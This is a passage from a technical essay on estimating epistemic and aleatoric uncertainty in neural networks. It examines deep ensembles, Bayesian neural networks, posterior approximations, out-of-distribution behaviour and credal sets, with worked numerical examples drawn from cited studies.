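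One can estimate the second-order distribution for an existing classifier without retraining it. To do this, one groups inputs by the classifier's output, collects several labels for each input in a sample, and uses the observed label shares as the distribution. Two labels per input give only a crude approximation, because a truly ambiguous scan will get two matching labels half the time. The approximation improves with the square root of the number of labels per input, but the number of inputs that must be labelled rises quickly. With two classes and two labels per input, a bound from Ahdritz and colleagues implies that about 1,000 labelled inputs per group are enough to estimate the distribution of label shares to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With ten classes and ten labels, the same bound gives nearly 13 million. If one measures uncertainty by squared error instead of entropy, two labels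 per input are enough in the yes-or-no case. Ahdritz and colleagues also report useful decompositions in image classification experiments.

### What counts as a second label

The second label must be another independent draw from the same true distribution, with the input and all the hidden facts unchanged. A second doctor's label qualifies if they read the scan without seeing the first opinion. If they copy the first doctor, the labels agree even on ambiguous scans, and the network's estimate of its own ignorance will wrongly include chance. Using a similar scan from another patient assumes that both patients have the same chance of needing a cast, which the network may have got wrong. Independent labels are easiest to get when a small network is trained to imitate a large one, because the large one can supply as many answers as needed. Those answers can be used to measure only what the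 small network doesn't know about the large one, not the large network's mistakes.

Paired labels also don't help where there are no labels. In Young's example, two labels at *X* = 0 are unrelated coin flips and contain no more information about the hidden bit than one label does. The guarantees apply to inputs like those in the paired data.

An event that happens once has only one label. The geoengineering question will have one answer by 2040, and asking two forecasters today gives opinions that can't replace a second outcome. Their agreement may only mean that they read the same newspapers. Somebody could treat another unprecedented project as a draw from the same distribution, but the reported ignorance would then depend on whether the two projects are alike. Knight thought nobody could base that judgement on statistics. The lack of repetition also makes forecasts of single events hard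 to check.

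## Deep ensembles: what disagreement between networks measures

A designer who has only one label per input can still train several networks on the same data and compare their answers. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed this method, the *deep ensemble*, in 2017. It has four steps:

1. Choose a network that outputs a whole predictive distribution, such as class probabilities, or a mean and a variance if the outcome is a number.
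2. Make several copies, typically five, with different random starting weights. Train each copy separately on the full training set with a proper scoring rule such as log loss, shuffling the examples differently each time.
3. Average the copies' predicted probabilities.
4. Use the disagreement between the copies as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For classes, this is the mutual-information term, and for numbers it is the variance of the predicted means.

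The copies end up different because the loss of a large network has many low points, and the starting weights affect which one training reaches. Two copies can agree on nearly every training example and still disagree on other inputs.

Averaging the networks' predictions improves them even if nobody looks at how much the networks disagree. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class, their log losses average 0.655, but the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of only 0.511. The ensemble's log loss can never be higher than the average loss of its members. A good score for an ensemble therefore doesn't prove that the disagreement between its members measures ignorance.

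Much of the method's reputation comes from a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, who tested networks on inputs that moved gradually away from the training data, such as increasingly distorted photographs. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, but deep ensembles performed best on most measures. Those measures mostly scored the averaged prediction, and the evidence for disagreement itself is more mixed. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) cites cases where the ordinary uncertainty of a single network was better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

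### Same data, different starting points

A trained network's predictions can differ from the truth because of a consistent error, which would appear in nearly every training run, or because of variation between runs. Jiménez and colleagues divide this variation into the part due to the particular training set and the part due to the training procedure, including the random starting weights. All members of a deep ensemble are trained on the same data, so comparing them can reveal only the variation due to the procedure.

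Suppose several networks learn a coin's probability of heads from the same 100 tosses, 50 of them heads. The loss is lowest at 0.5, so training brings every network to 0.5 and they do not disagree. But a different set of 100 tosses would typically give an estimate about 0.05 away. A predictor who knew that the coin came from the box would also have a belief with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the ensemble's spread of 0 is too low by either measure.

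Jiménez and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data. The true curve swings up and down about seven times for inputs between 0 and 0.4 and is simple after that. The noise is close to zero on the left and grows towards the right. They trained a ten-network ensemble on one data set. For reference, they drew 20 data sets from the same source and trained ten networks with different starting weights on each, so the predictions of these 200 networks varied with both the data and the starting weights.

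| Training examples | Variance among the 200 reference networks | Variance within the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

The ensemble's figures varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the shortfall is large. Missing variation between data sets may not fully explain it. Jiménez and colleagues also tried a bootstrap ensemble, in which each network trains on a random resample of the data. That should restore some of the variation, but with 100 examples the ensemble's variance was only 0.006. They argue that resampling can only reuse the examples already in the data set.

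The reference networks also help explain why de Jong and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement followed training-set size so closely. Starting weights matter less when there are more data, so the variation from the training procedure shrinks along with the variation from the data. An ensemble's disagreement can therefore fall as the training set grows, as epistemic uncertainty should, and still greatly underestimate that uncertainty.

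### Why a shared mistake looks like noise

Disagreement also doesn't measure mistakes that all the networks share. On the left of the artificial curve, the networks had not learned the rapid swings and made similar errors, so their disagreement stayed low. The errors instead raised the ensemble's estimate of the noise, although the true noise was close to zero.

This follows from the loss function. At one input, let the true mean be *f*, the variance of the noise *s*², and the network's predicted mean *m*. An outcome *y* misses the prediction by (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *m*). Squaring this and averaging over many outcomes gives

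average of (*y* − *m*)² = *s*² + (*f* − *m*)²,

because *y* − *f* is zero on average, which removes the cross term. The log loss for a numerical outcome is lowest when the predicted variance equals this average, so the fitted variance is the true noise plus the squared error of the mean. (Jiménez and colleagues' main text gives a formula that counts the noise twice, but their appendix has the correct one.)

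For example, suppose the true mean is 1, the noise has a variance of 0.04, and every network predicts a mean of 0.5. Each network fits a variance of 0.29, of which 0.25 is the squared error of its mean. Since the networks agree, the ensemble estimates aleatoric uncertainty as 0.29 and epistemic uncertainty as 0.

If half the networks predict 0.5 and the other half 1.5, each fits a variance of 0.29, and the spread of their means adds 0.25. The ensemble's total variance is then 0.54, although its averaged prediction is exactly right and the only remaining error is noise with variance 0.04.

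The derivation assumes that the training errors to which a network fits its predicted variance are similar to the errors it makes on new cases. This assumption fails if the network has memorized its training labels.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend using held-out data or expert knowledge to check separately for consistent error, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The check is good advice, but an ensemble's disagreement can also be much too large, so it is not always a lower bound.

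### When training has one best answer

Young proves that disagreement can disappear while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. The proof makes three assumptions:

- A single prediction rule has the lowest expected loss, and the networks can express it.
- Training brings every network close to that rule, whatever its starting weights.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes smoothly with the predictions, and is 0 when the networks agree.

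Under these assumptions, enough training reduces the disagreement to 0. The true epistemic uncertainty is a property of the problem, so longer training does not change it.

Young demonstrates this with the hidden bit from earlier, in the version where labels at *X* = 1 are wrong 10% of the time. Each network trains on a stream of simulated tasks, each with a new hidden bit. In each task, the network receives 12 labels from *X* = 0 and predicts a label at *X* = 1. The 12 labels contain no information about the bit, so answering 50% every time gives the lowest possible loss. In ensembles of eight networks, the mutual-information term fell from 0.231 after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value remained 0.368.

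If an ensemble represented this ignorance correctly, half its members would predict 10% and half would predict 90%. Log loss instead pushes every member to the average, 50%, for the same reason it doesn't train a single network to report a spread.

The assumptions fit networks that train on an unlimited supply of simulated tasks, but they are a poor fit for an ordinary ensemble trained once on a fixed data set, because many functions may match the training examples equally well.

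### When the starting weights decide

Young's other result covers a simple case of that kind, a linear model with more weights than training examples. It assumes that the labels have no noise and that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, runs until the model fits the training data perfectly.

For example, a model might predict *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and have only one training example, the input (1, 0) with the label 3. Training moves *w*₁ to 3. Because *x*₂ is 0 in the example, the loss does not depend on *w*₂, and training leaves *w*₂ unchanged. The trained model's prediction for the input (0, 1) is therefore the initial value of *w*₂.

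If the designer draws the starting weights with standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance at (0, 1) is α². That is 0.01 for α = 0.1 and 100 for α = 10, with the same data and the same perfect fit. The correct variance depends on the predictor's prior belief about *w*₂. If that belief has standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ², and the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)².

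Young checked the general formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 models. The measured variances matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. They equalled the true epistemic variance only where α equalled τ.

Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty is too harsh for the linear case. At (2, 0), every model predicts exactly 6, so the variance is correctly 0. At (0, 2), the variance is four times as large as at (0, 1), both for the ensemble and for an ideal predictor. If the initial belief is equally wide in every direction, the ensemble's variance is wrong only by a constant factor, so it correctly shows where epistemic uncertainty is greater and by what ratio.

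Practical ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases, according to Young, because designers tune the starting weights and stop training early.

### Less disagreement in larger networks

Averaging can also hide disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, grouped 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, then averaged the predictions within each group and compared the groups. Larger groups disagreed less, even about photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Disagreement also became somewhat less effective for detecting those photographs.

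The same thing happens with any independent estimates. If individual predictions have a variance of 0.04, averages of four have a variance of 0.01. The rest of the disagreement remains within the groups, but comparing the groups' averages doesn't measure it.

Kirsch suggests that a large network may act like an ensemble by averaging over many internal parts. In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never trained on. Kirsch then extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks did.

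This is suggestive, but the extraction procedure selected sub-networks for being different as well as accurate, so it may have produced some of the disagreement between them. Kirsch presents internal averaging as a hypothesis and accepts that other explanations are possible. Kirsch also cites a theory of infinitely wide networks in which every starting point leads to the same function. That result holds only if the outputs of the untrained networks are negligible. Otherwise, part of the starting function persists away from the data, as *w*₂ does in the two-weight example.

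Disagreement can shrink without becoming less useful. In the digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at distinguishing clothing from digits, even though the average gap between their uncertainty scores for the two had narrowed. Kirsch notes, however, that Fellaji and Pennerath found similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 did significantly worse as they got wider.

### Graph networks that agree too much

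The design of a network can also make its copies agree. A graph network works on points joined by links, such as places on a road map, and predicts a value for each point by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested five-member ensembles of such networks on eight data sets. One task was to fill in missing traffic speeds on a road network:

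| Method | Log loss | Root-mean-square error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same average and spread everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant guess but had a much worse log loss, because it was overconfident. The Bayesian graph network made errors of about the same size as the ensemble's and had a far better log loss, so graph networks can estimate uncertainty better than the ensemble did on this task. The Gaussian process, a statistical method that here assumes nearby roads have similar speeds, also became more uncertain further from the measured points. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the measured points.

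On the other data sets, ensembles generally beat the constant guess but improved only slightly on a single network. In classification, they gave the correct test labels less than 1% more probability, compared with about 20% in well-known image benchmarks. For numerical outcomes, the gains were typically about 5%. To find out where the gains came from, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's averaged prediction but removed the networks' disagreement from its variance. On two of the three data sets in this test, the log loss hardly changed, so the ensembles had improved mainly because averaging made their predictions a little more accurate.

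The members had found different weights for nearly the same function. Their weights differed enough that averaging them generally produced a worse network. Vieira and colleagues offer the partial explanation that graph networks tend to give neighbouring points similar predictions. If all the members match the known values and their predictions change little between neighbours, they can't disagree much.

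Suppose the known speeds at two points on a road are 50 and 60, with one unmeasured point between them. Define the roughness of a prediction as the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. If the prediction for the middle point is *z*, the roughness is

(*z* − 50)² + (60 − *z*)² = 50 + 2(*z* − 55)².

If the average roughness across the networks is at most 52, the variance of *z* cannot exceed 1. The networks would all predict roughly 55 even if a traffic jam had cut the true speed to 20. Vieira and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for any graph. Their proof doesn't establish how smooth a trained network will be, but the largest gain for numerical outcomes (about 14%) came on a data set where linked points tend to differ, as expected under this explanation.

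### The Bayesian defence

Defenders of ensembles often describe them as approximate Bayesian inference, which starts with a belief about the possible functions and updates it with data. The two-weight example supports this description when α equals τ, because the spread of the trained models then exactly matches the updated belief.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer built on this idea in 2018 with *randomized prior functions*. Each member of their ensemble adds the output of a trainable network to that of a random network whose weights never change. Training makes the sum fit the data, while the fixed networks keep the members' predictions different where there are no data. The epinet's fixed random component serves a similar purpose.

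Ensembles need further steps to handle noisy labels. Suppose the initial belief about a number *w* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and *w* is then measured as 2, with noise that also has a variance of 1. The updated belief has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. If an ordinary ensemble were trained to fit the measurement, every member would give 2, so the members would not disagree.

The ensemble has the correct spread if each member gets a starting value drawn from the initial belief and its own copy of the measurement with fresh noise added, and if the loss penalizes distance from both values equally. Each member then settles halfway between the two. Each value has a variance of 1, so the halfway points have a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. As Young points out, ordinary ensembles do not meet these conditions. The method also requires someone to choose the initial belief, and a random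 network seldom describes well what people believed about X-rays before seeing the data.

Steger and colleagues describe a deep ensemble as a Bayesian method without the part that pushes the networks apart during training. The full method includes this push and also pulls each network towards weights that fit the data and the initial belief. With infinitely many networks and a suitable measure of similarity, the distribution of the networks matches the updated belief. The five or ten networks in a deep ensemble depend on their different starting weights to reach different solutions.

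Very different weights can produce the same function, so pushing the weights apart does not guarantee different predictions. Steger and colleagues therefore push the predictions apart directly, using a shared network with several final layers as the ensemble members to reduce computation. They do this on unlabelled images from other collections, or on training images whose patches have been shuffled, because forcing disagreement on ordinary training images harms the predictions. They report competitive results for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar images. However, the members disagree about unfamiliar images partly because they were trained to, so successful detection is weak evidence that the amount of disagreement is correct.

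### Correcting the scale

An existing ensemble may be worth correcting if its main fault is scale. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) does this with two constants. The first divides every network's scores, which mainly adjusts the estimate of chance. The second multiplies the difference between each network's scores and the ensemble's average, which adjusts the disagreement. *JUCAL* uses the pair that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples.

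Suppose two networks give "cast" scores of 1 and 3, with "no cast" fixed at 0. These scores correspond to probabilities of 73% and 95%, which average 84%. If the first constant is 1 and the second is 2, the scores become 0 and 4, and the average probability falls to 74%. If both networks had given a score of 2, the average would have stayed at 88%. The correction lowers confidence where the networks disagree. The usual method can't distinguish chance from disagreement because it rescales the averaged prediction with a single constant.

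In text-classification tests, the method lowered log loss by up to 15% compared with leading alternatives. The sets of labels needed to include the right one with high confidence, usually 99%, were up to 20% smaller. On most data sets, five corrected networks beat 50 networks adjusted in the usual way. For corrected ensembles of 50, the epistemic estimate fell on all six tasks when the training set grew from a tenth of the data to all of it, while the aleatoric estimate usually had no consistent trend. Heiss and colleagues call these results preliminary, but they are good evidence that disagreement between networks is informative once its scale is corrected.

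Rescaling can't create disagreement where there is none. In Young's experiment with the hidden bit, the trained networks all predict about 50%, so their differences stay close to zero after rescaling. Rescaling also can't create disagreement about a mistake that all the networks share. The held-out examples must also contain evidence about the right scale. In the two-weight example, held-out inputs of the form (*x*₁, 0) never involve *w*₂, so every value of the second constant would fit them equally well.

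The geoengineering question has no held-out cases. The networks in a forecasting ensemble would share the same historical record and the same list of possible outcomes, so even close agreement among them would not make their probability well founded.

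## Bayesian neural networks: what the posterior covers and leaves out

The members of a deep ensemble disagree in regions without data by an amount that depends on their random starting weights. In a *Bayesian neural network*, the designer instead chooses a probability distribution over the weights, called the *prior*, before training, and Bayes' rule updates it with the data.

Suppose a network has only three possible settings of its weights, which are equally probable under the prior. The *likelihood* of a setting is the probability that a network with those weights gives to all the training labels together. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood, and rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the *posterior*:

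| Setting | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Probability of "cast" for a new scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.08 | 40% | 0.9 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.08 | 40% | 0.5 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.04 | 20% | 0.1 |

The network's prediction is 0.58, the average of the three settings' predictions weighted by the posterior. Its entropy is 0.680, the sum of the average entropy of the three predictions (0.472) and the mutual-information term (0.208).

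In ordinary training, designers often add a penalty that keeps the weights small. Dayton, Schizas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* that such a penalty corresponds to the negative logarithm of a prior. Training with the penalty finds only the peak of the posterior. The Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior, but real networks have millions of weights that can each take any value, so nobody can calculate that average exactly.

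### Four approximations

*Variational inference* approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. Training adjusts the means and widths to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior. This divergence can't be computed directly because the true posterior is unknown, but minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the expected log loss on the training data plus the divergence from the prior, both of which can be estimated.

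Independent curves can't represent how two weights compensate for each other. Suppose the data mainly determine the sum of two weights, so each weight has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The best independent curves have a variance of only 0.19 each. If the prediction for a new input depends on the difference between the weights, the prediction's variance should be 3.8, but the approximation gives 0.38.

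The *Laplace approximation* takes an existing trained network and measures how sharply the penalized loss rises around its solution. A steep rise means the data determine the weights well, so the method fits a narrow bell curve around them. It ignores any other good solutions. For a network with a million weights, the full table of curvatures would have 10¹² entries, so practical versions simplify the table or, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, cover only the last layer.

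Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, the designer leaves the switching on after training, runs the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, and compares the answers. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that one can interpret this as a form of variational inference. The method takes little computation, but the designer usually fixes the share of units to switch off, so the share doesn't fall as data accumulate, and training can only make the network less sensitive to the switching.

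*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose low points are the most probable weights. It gives the particle a random push and simulates its path. The end of the path becomes the next sample, unless a correction step rejects it. With enough time, the samples follow the true posterior, but any finite run may miss important regions.

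### Does a better posterior give better uncertainty?

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to study the posterior of a modern image classifier without the usual shortcuts. They ran it on 512 specialized processors, and the CIFAR-10 experiment took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They then compared the result with methods that need less computation, using ordinary test images and versions corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects.

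| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Distance from Hamiltonian predictions, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |

Langevin sampling adds noise to ordinary training steps and takes less computation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The distance between two predictions is the average share of probability that would have to move between classes to make them match. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the distance is between one run and two others combined, which shows how much the reference itself varies.

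On ordinary images, methods with predictions closer to the reference were more accurate, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also had the best log loss. The ranking for calibration was different, with ensembles and variational inference best on CIFAR-10. The ensemble's predictions were closer to the reference than those of variational inference, although researchers often describe ensembles as the non-Bayesian alternative.

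On corrupted images, the most faithful method lost its whole advantage over a single network, and its log loss was poor. Izmailov and other colleagues traced this to weights that the training data do not constrain, in a follow-up paper from the same year, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. The two-weight model from the discussion of ensembles shows the mechanism. If *x*₂ is 0 in every training example, the posterior for *w*₂ is the same as the prior. Ordinary training with a weight penalty pulls *w*₂ to 0, so *x*₂ has no effect on the trained network's output. If *x*₂ is a corner pixel that was black in every training image and noise brightens it at test time, each network sampled from the posterior adds a different random amount to the score.

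This extra spread follows correctly from the prior, so better sampling can't remove it. But the prior describes photographs poorly, because a speck of noise in the corner rarely changes what the picture shows.

Researchers had earlier disagreed about whether the exact posterior is worth having even on ordinary images. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks did worse than a single ordinary network unless the posterior was artificially sharpened, which is not part of Bayes' rule. Izmailov and colleagues got good results without sharpening, and attributed most of the benefit of sharpening to training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. These copies act somewhat like extra data, so they may justify a narrower posterior.

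Later work has reduced the computation needed for sampling by starting each run from a trained network. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, did this for small networks on artificial data with a known true function. When the network was the same size as the one that generated the data, sampling did better than an ensemble on small training sets and gave similar predictive uncertainty on large ones. A better approximation of the posterior therefore seems to help most when data are scarce and new inputs resemble the old ones. But Rügamer's tests used the right kind of model, so they don't show what happens with a wrong one.

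### Uncertainty far from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayes' rule does not guarantee that a Bayesian network will become less certain as inputs get less familiar, though people often expect it to. They imagine a model with just two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input. Once the data determine which one is right, no epistemic uncertainty remains for any input, including those far from the data.

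Whether uncertainty rises therefore depends on which functions the prior makes probable. D'Angelo and Henning study this with Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities directly to functions. A very wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process if the prior variance of its weights is inversely proportional to its width. The posterior of a Gaussian process can be calculated exactly when the outcomes are numerical.

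One common prior makes the correlation between the function's values at two inputs a distance *d* apart equal to exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where the designer chooses the length ℓ. After one noise-free observation, the variance at distance *d* from the observed input is its original value multiplied by 1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²). This leaves 22% of the variance at ℓ/2, 63% at ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ. An observation reduces uncertainty nearby and has almost no effect far away, so high uncertainty is a sign that an input is far from those observed.

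Standard networks have a different prior. Their units usually apply a rule called ReLU, which outputs the larger of the input and 0. In a network of such units without constant terms, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10, so an observation at one input also determines the output at 10 times that input. Constant terms weaken this pattern, but it shows why distance from the data need not increase uncertainty.

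In D'Angelo and Henning's experiments on a small artificial data set, uncertainty in ReLU networks did not reflect where the data were. This was true both for an infinitely wide network, where they calculated the posterior exactly, and for a finite one, where they sampled it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. When they replaced ReLU with a cosine function, which gives a prior close to the distance-based one, uncertainty rose away from the data. They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. One digit in the test set had much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing. Because they had chosen the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain picture of clothing, this shows that the uncertainties of the two groups overlap, but not by how much.

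Izmailov and colleagues' network detected unfamiliar images, but not especially well. The probability that it was less confident about a photograph of a house number than about a CIFAR-10 image was 0.88. The equivalent figure was 0.85 for an ensemble and 0.99 for the Mahalanobis method, which measures distance directly. The network's score used the confidence of its averaged prediction, so it combined aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

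High uncertainty far from the data can also be wrong. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a repeating curve with two priors. With a distance-based prior, predictions became uncertain outside the observed range, which is desirable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. With a prior that favoured repeating functions, uncertainty stayed low there, and the average squared error on test data was about half as large (0.014 against 0.029). The low uncertainty is justified if the curve repeats outside the range, but the data inside the range can't prove that it does.

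### More data and larger networks

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more training data and rise with more weights, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They tested ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout, varying the number of training examples and the width of the networks.

On handwritten digits, the mutual-information term fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks trained on few images, instead of peaking there as expected. Similarly, the average uncertainty of an ensemble of more advanced networks rose as the training set grew to about 1,000 images and fell only after that. In the CIFAR-10 tests, wide networks trained on few images and small networks trained on many tended to be more uncertain about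 familiar pictures than about unfamiliar ones of house numbers, so using the estimate to detect unfamiliar pictures was worse than guessing. Kirsch, who had independently noticed that disagreement falls as networks get larger, also reports this for modern vision models.

Fellaji and Pennerath describe this as a problem with Bayesian networks, but they tested two approximations and never sampled the posterior. With very few images, the exact posterior stays close to the prior for most inputs, so a near-zero estimate of epistemic uncertainty probably comes from the approximations. They also fixed the number of passes through the training data, which may have contributed. A small training set then allows few weight updates, and networks that start with similar predictions will still agree after so few updates.

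The expectation that uncertainty should keep rising with network size is also doubtful. Under the prior that makes wide networks behave like Gaussian processes, the distribution over functions converges as width grows. Predictive uncertainty, if computed exactly, should then level off even though the number of uncertain weights keeps increasing.

Rügamer proves that a network's weights can remain uncertain even when its predictions are certain. Suppose a network has one input and one ReLU unit, whose input and output weights are both 2. For positive *x*, it outputs 4*x*. A network with two units can produce the same function if both weights are 1 in the first unit, which contributes *x*, and √3 in the second, which contributes 3*x*. The squared weights add up to 8 in both cases, so a bell-curve prior doesn't favour either version. By Rügamer's formula, every way of splitting the 4*x* between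 the two units is equally probable here, even after infinite data.

In tests with up to 16,384 examples, the variance of the predictions fell towards zero while the variance of the weights stayed about the same. Rügamer counts the remaining weight variance as epistemic uncertainty that no data can reduce. But learning the true division would not change any prediction, so this variance is not ignorance about the outcome. It matters for methods that work on the weights directly, such as those that protect "important" weights while a network learns a new task. Uncertainty about predictions should be measured by how much the functions disagree.

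### When every hypothesis is wrong

All of this concerns uncertainty among hypotheses the model includes. D'Angelo and Henning acknowledge that a distribution over weights leaves out uncertainty about whether the model itself is wrong.

Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on for 100 tosses. A Bayesian model assumes that the tosses are independent and starts with a flat prior over the coin's bias *p*. The likelihood is *p*⁵⁰(1 − *p*)⁵⁰, whatever order the heads and tails came in. The posterior is therefore the same as for the coin from the box after 50 heads in 100 random tosses, with a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mutual-information term of 0.005. Under the model, nearly all the uncertainty about the next toss is due to chance, but anyone looking at the list would predict heads.

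More data makes this worse because the posterior narrows further around 50%. After 1,000 alternating tosses, its standard deviation is 0.016. The model's forecasts are calibrated, because half the tosses land heads, and its log loss is 0.693 per toss, the same as the expected loss for a fair coin. If *x* includes the previous toss, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and all the uncertainty is due to ignorance, but the posterior attributes almost all of it to chance.

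A flexible neural network could learn to alternate if its input included the previous toss. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the error from an inadequate model class disappears for networks that can approximate any function, although limited data and weight penalties still bias what they learn. But extra hidden units can't replace a missing input, correct a wrong assumption that examples are independent, or add an outcome that the designer left out.

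### Wider models and model checks

A Bayesian can reply that the problem is the choice of hypotheses, and that the remedy is to include more. Suppose a second model has each toss differ from the previous one with an unknown probability, again with a flat prior. After 99 changes in 99 opportunities, it gives heads a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

Bayes' rule also applies to the choice between the two models. The first gives the 100 results a probability of about 10⁻³¹, and the second gives them 1/200. Even if the second model has a prior probability of only one in a million, 24 alternating tosses are enough to make it more likely than not. This is a strength of the Bayesian approach, because a hypothesis that starts out very improbable can quickly become the more probable one when the evidence favours it.

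But the wider model also misses some patterns. If the coin repeats HHTT, the outcome changes on 49 of 99 opportunities, and the wider model again predicts about 50%. A model that remembers two tosses learns HHTT, but on HHHTTT its prediction stays near 50% for two tosses out of three. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every computer program that could generate the data, which would include all such patterns, but no computer can carry out the full calculation. Another option is to reserve some probability for unlisted hypotheses, but that still requires specifying how well they predict the data.

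Another reply is to test the model against the data it was fitted to. In a *posterior predictive check*, the analyst draws a bias from the posterior, simulates 100 tosses, measures some feature of the result, and repeats this many times. The independent model typically produces about 49 changes between heads and tails, give or take 5. The real sequence has 99, so the model clearly doesn't fit. The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, uses the number of changes in this way to test whether trials are independent.

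Such a check can reveal a false assumption even when no one has specified an alternative, which Bayes' rule cannot do by itself. But the analyst has to choose a feature that reveals the problem. Counting heads gives 50, as expected, so the model passes. A repeating HHTT pattern passes both checks, since it has 50 heads and 49 changes, and fails only if someone thinks to compare tosses two places apart. A failed check also doesn't provide a new probability, so the analyst still has to invent a better model.

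Neither remedy can distinguish hypotheses that assign the same probability to all the data so far. Under one rule, the coin alternates forever, and under another, it alternates for 100 tosses and then always lands tails. Both give the observed sequence a probability of 1, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors, and every check on the first 100 tosses gives the same result for both. Experience with coins and machines is a good reason to favour the first rule. Similarly, in the geoengineering question, a record without any planetary-scale spraying fits both a world where none happens before 2040 and a world where some does. But nobody has comparable experience to justify the prior in that case, and the posterior looks the same whether the prior was well founded or a guess.

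## Networks that return sets of probabilities

A Bayesian neural network needs a prior, even when its designer has no good reason to choose one prior over another. The designer can instead repeat the calculation with several priors and keep all the resulting probability distributions. These form a credal set, and the lowest and highest probabilities they assign to an outcome form an interval.

For a coin from the box that somebody filled by an unknown method, one prior treats the coin as though it had already landed heads twice in ten tosses, and another as though it had landed heads eight times. The interval for the probability of heads starts at 0.2–0.8. It narrows to 0.35–0.65 after ten real tosses with five heads, and to 0.47–0.53 after 100 tosses with 50 heads. For the box with known contents, one prior is enough and the prediction before any toss is exactly 0.5, so the set of probabilities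 distinguishes the two boxes.

### Three ways to build a set

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to neural networks. The designer picks several priors for the weights and several network designs, then uses variational inference to approximate a posterior for each combination. Three priors and three designs give nine posteriors, and so nine predictions for each input. The credal set contains those nine predictions and every weighted average of them. Caprio and colleagues say that two to five priors and designs are usually enough, but the computation grows with every combination. They report better results than an ensemble of Bayesian networks in predicting motion for self-driving cars and in modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas.

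It takes less computation to build intervals from networks that already exist. Suppose three members of an ensemble classify a picture:

| Network | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Interval | 0.4–0.6 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.1–0.3 |

The credal set then contains every distribution that stays within all three intervals. Some of these, such as 0.6 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.2 for deer, are not weighted averages of the networks' predictions. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) describes a smaller set that contains only the predictions and their weighted averages.

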